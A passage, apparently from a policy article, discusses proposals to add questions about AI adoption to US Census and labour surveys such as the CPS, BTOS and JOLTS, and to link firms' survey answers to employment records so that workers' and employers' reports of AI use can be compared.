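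Goldschlag also wants AI questions in the CPS, and annual AI questions for firms in the BTOS and the Census Bureau's larger Annual Business Survey. He would add questions to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), including about how many hires and departures were due to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation would give JOLTS a low priority, because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month and a longer form could discourage some of them from responding.

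Goldschlag's most useful proposal for the problem of who answers is to link firms' survey responses to government records of who works for whom, though he mainly wants to compare hiring and departures at firms that do and don't use AI. If the Census Bureau also matched people in its household surveys to those records, it could count the workers who say they use AI but whose employers say nobody there does.
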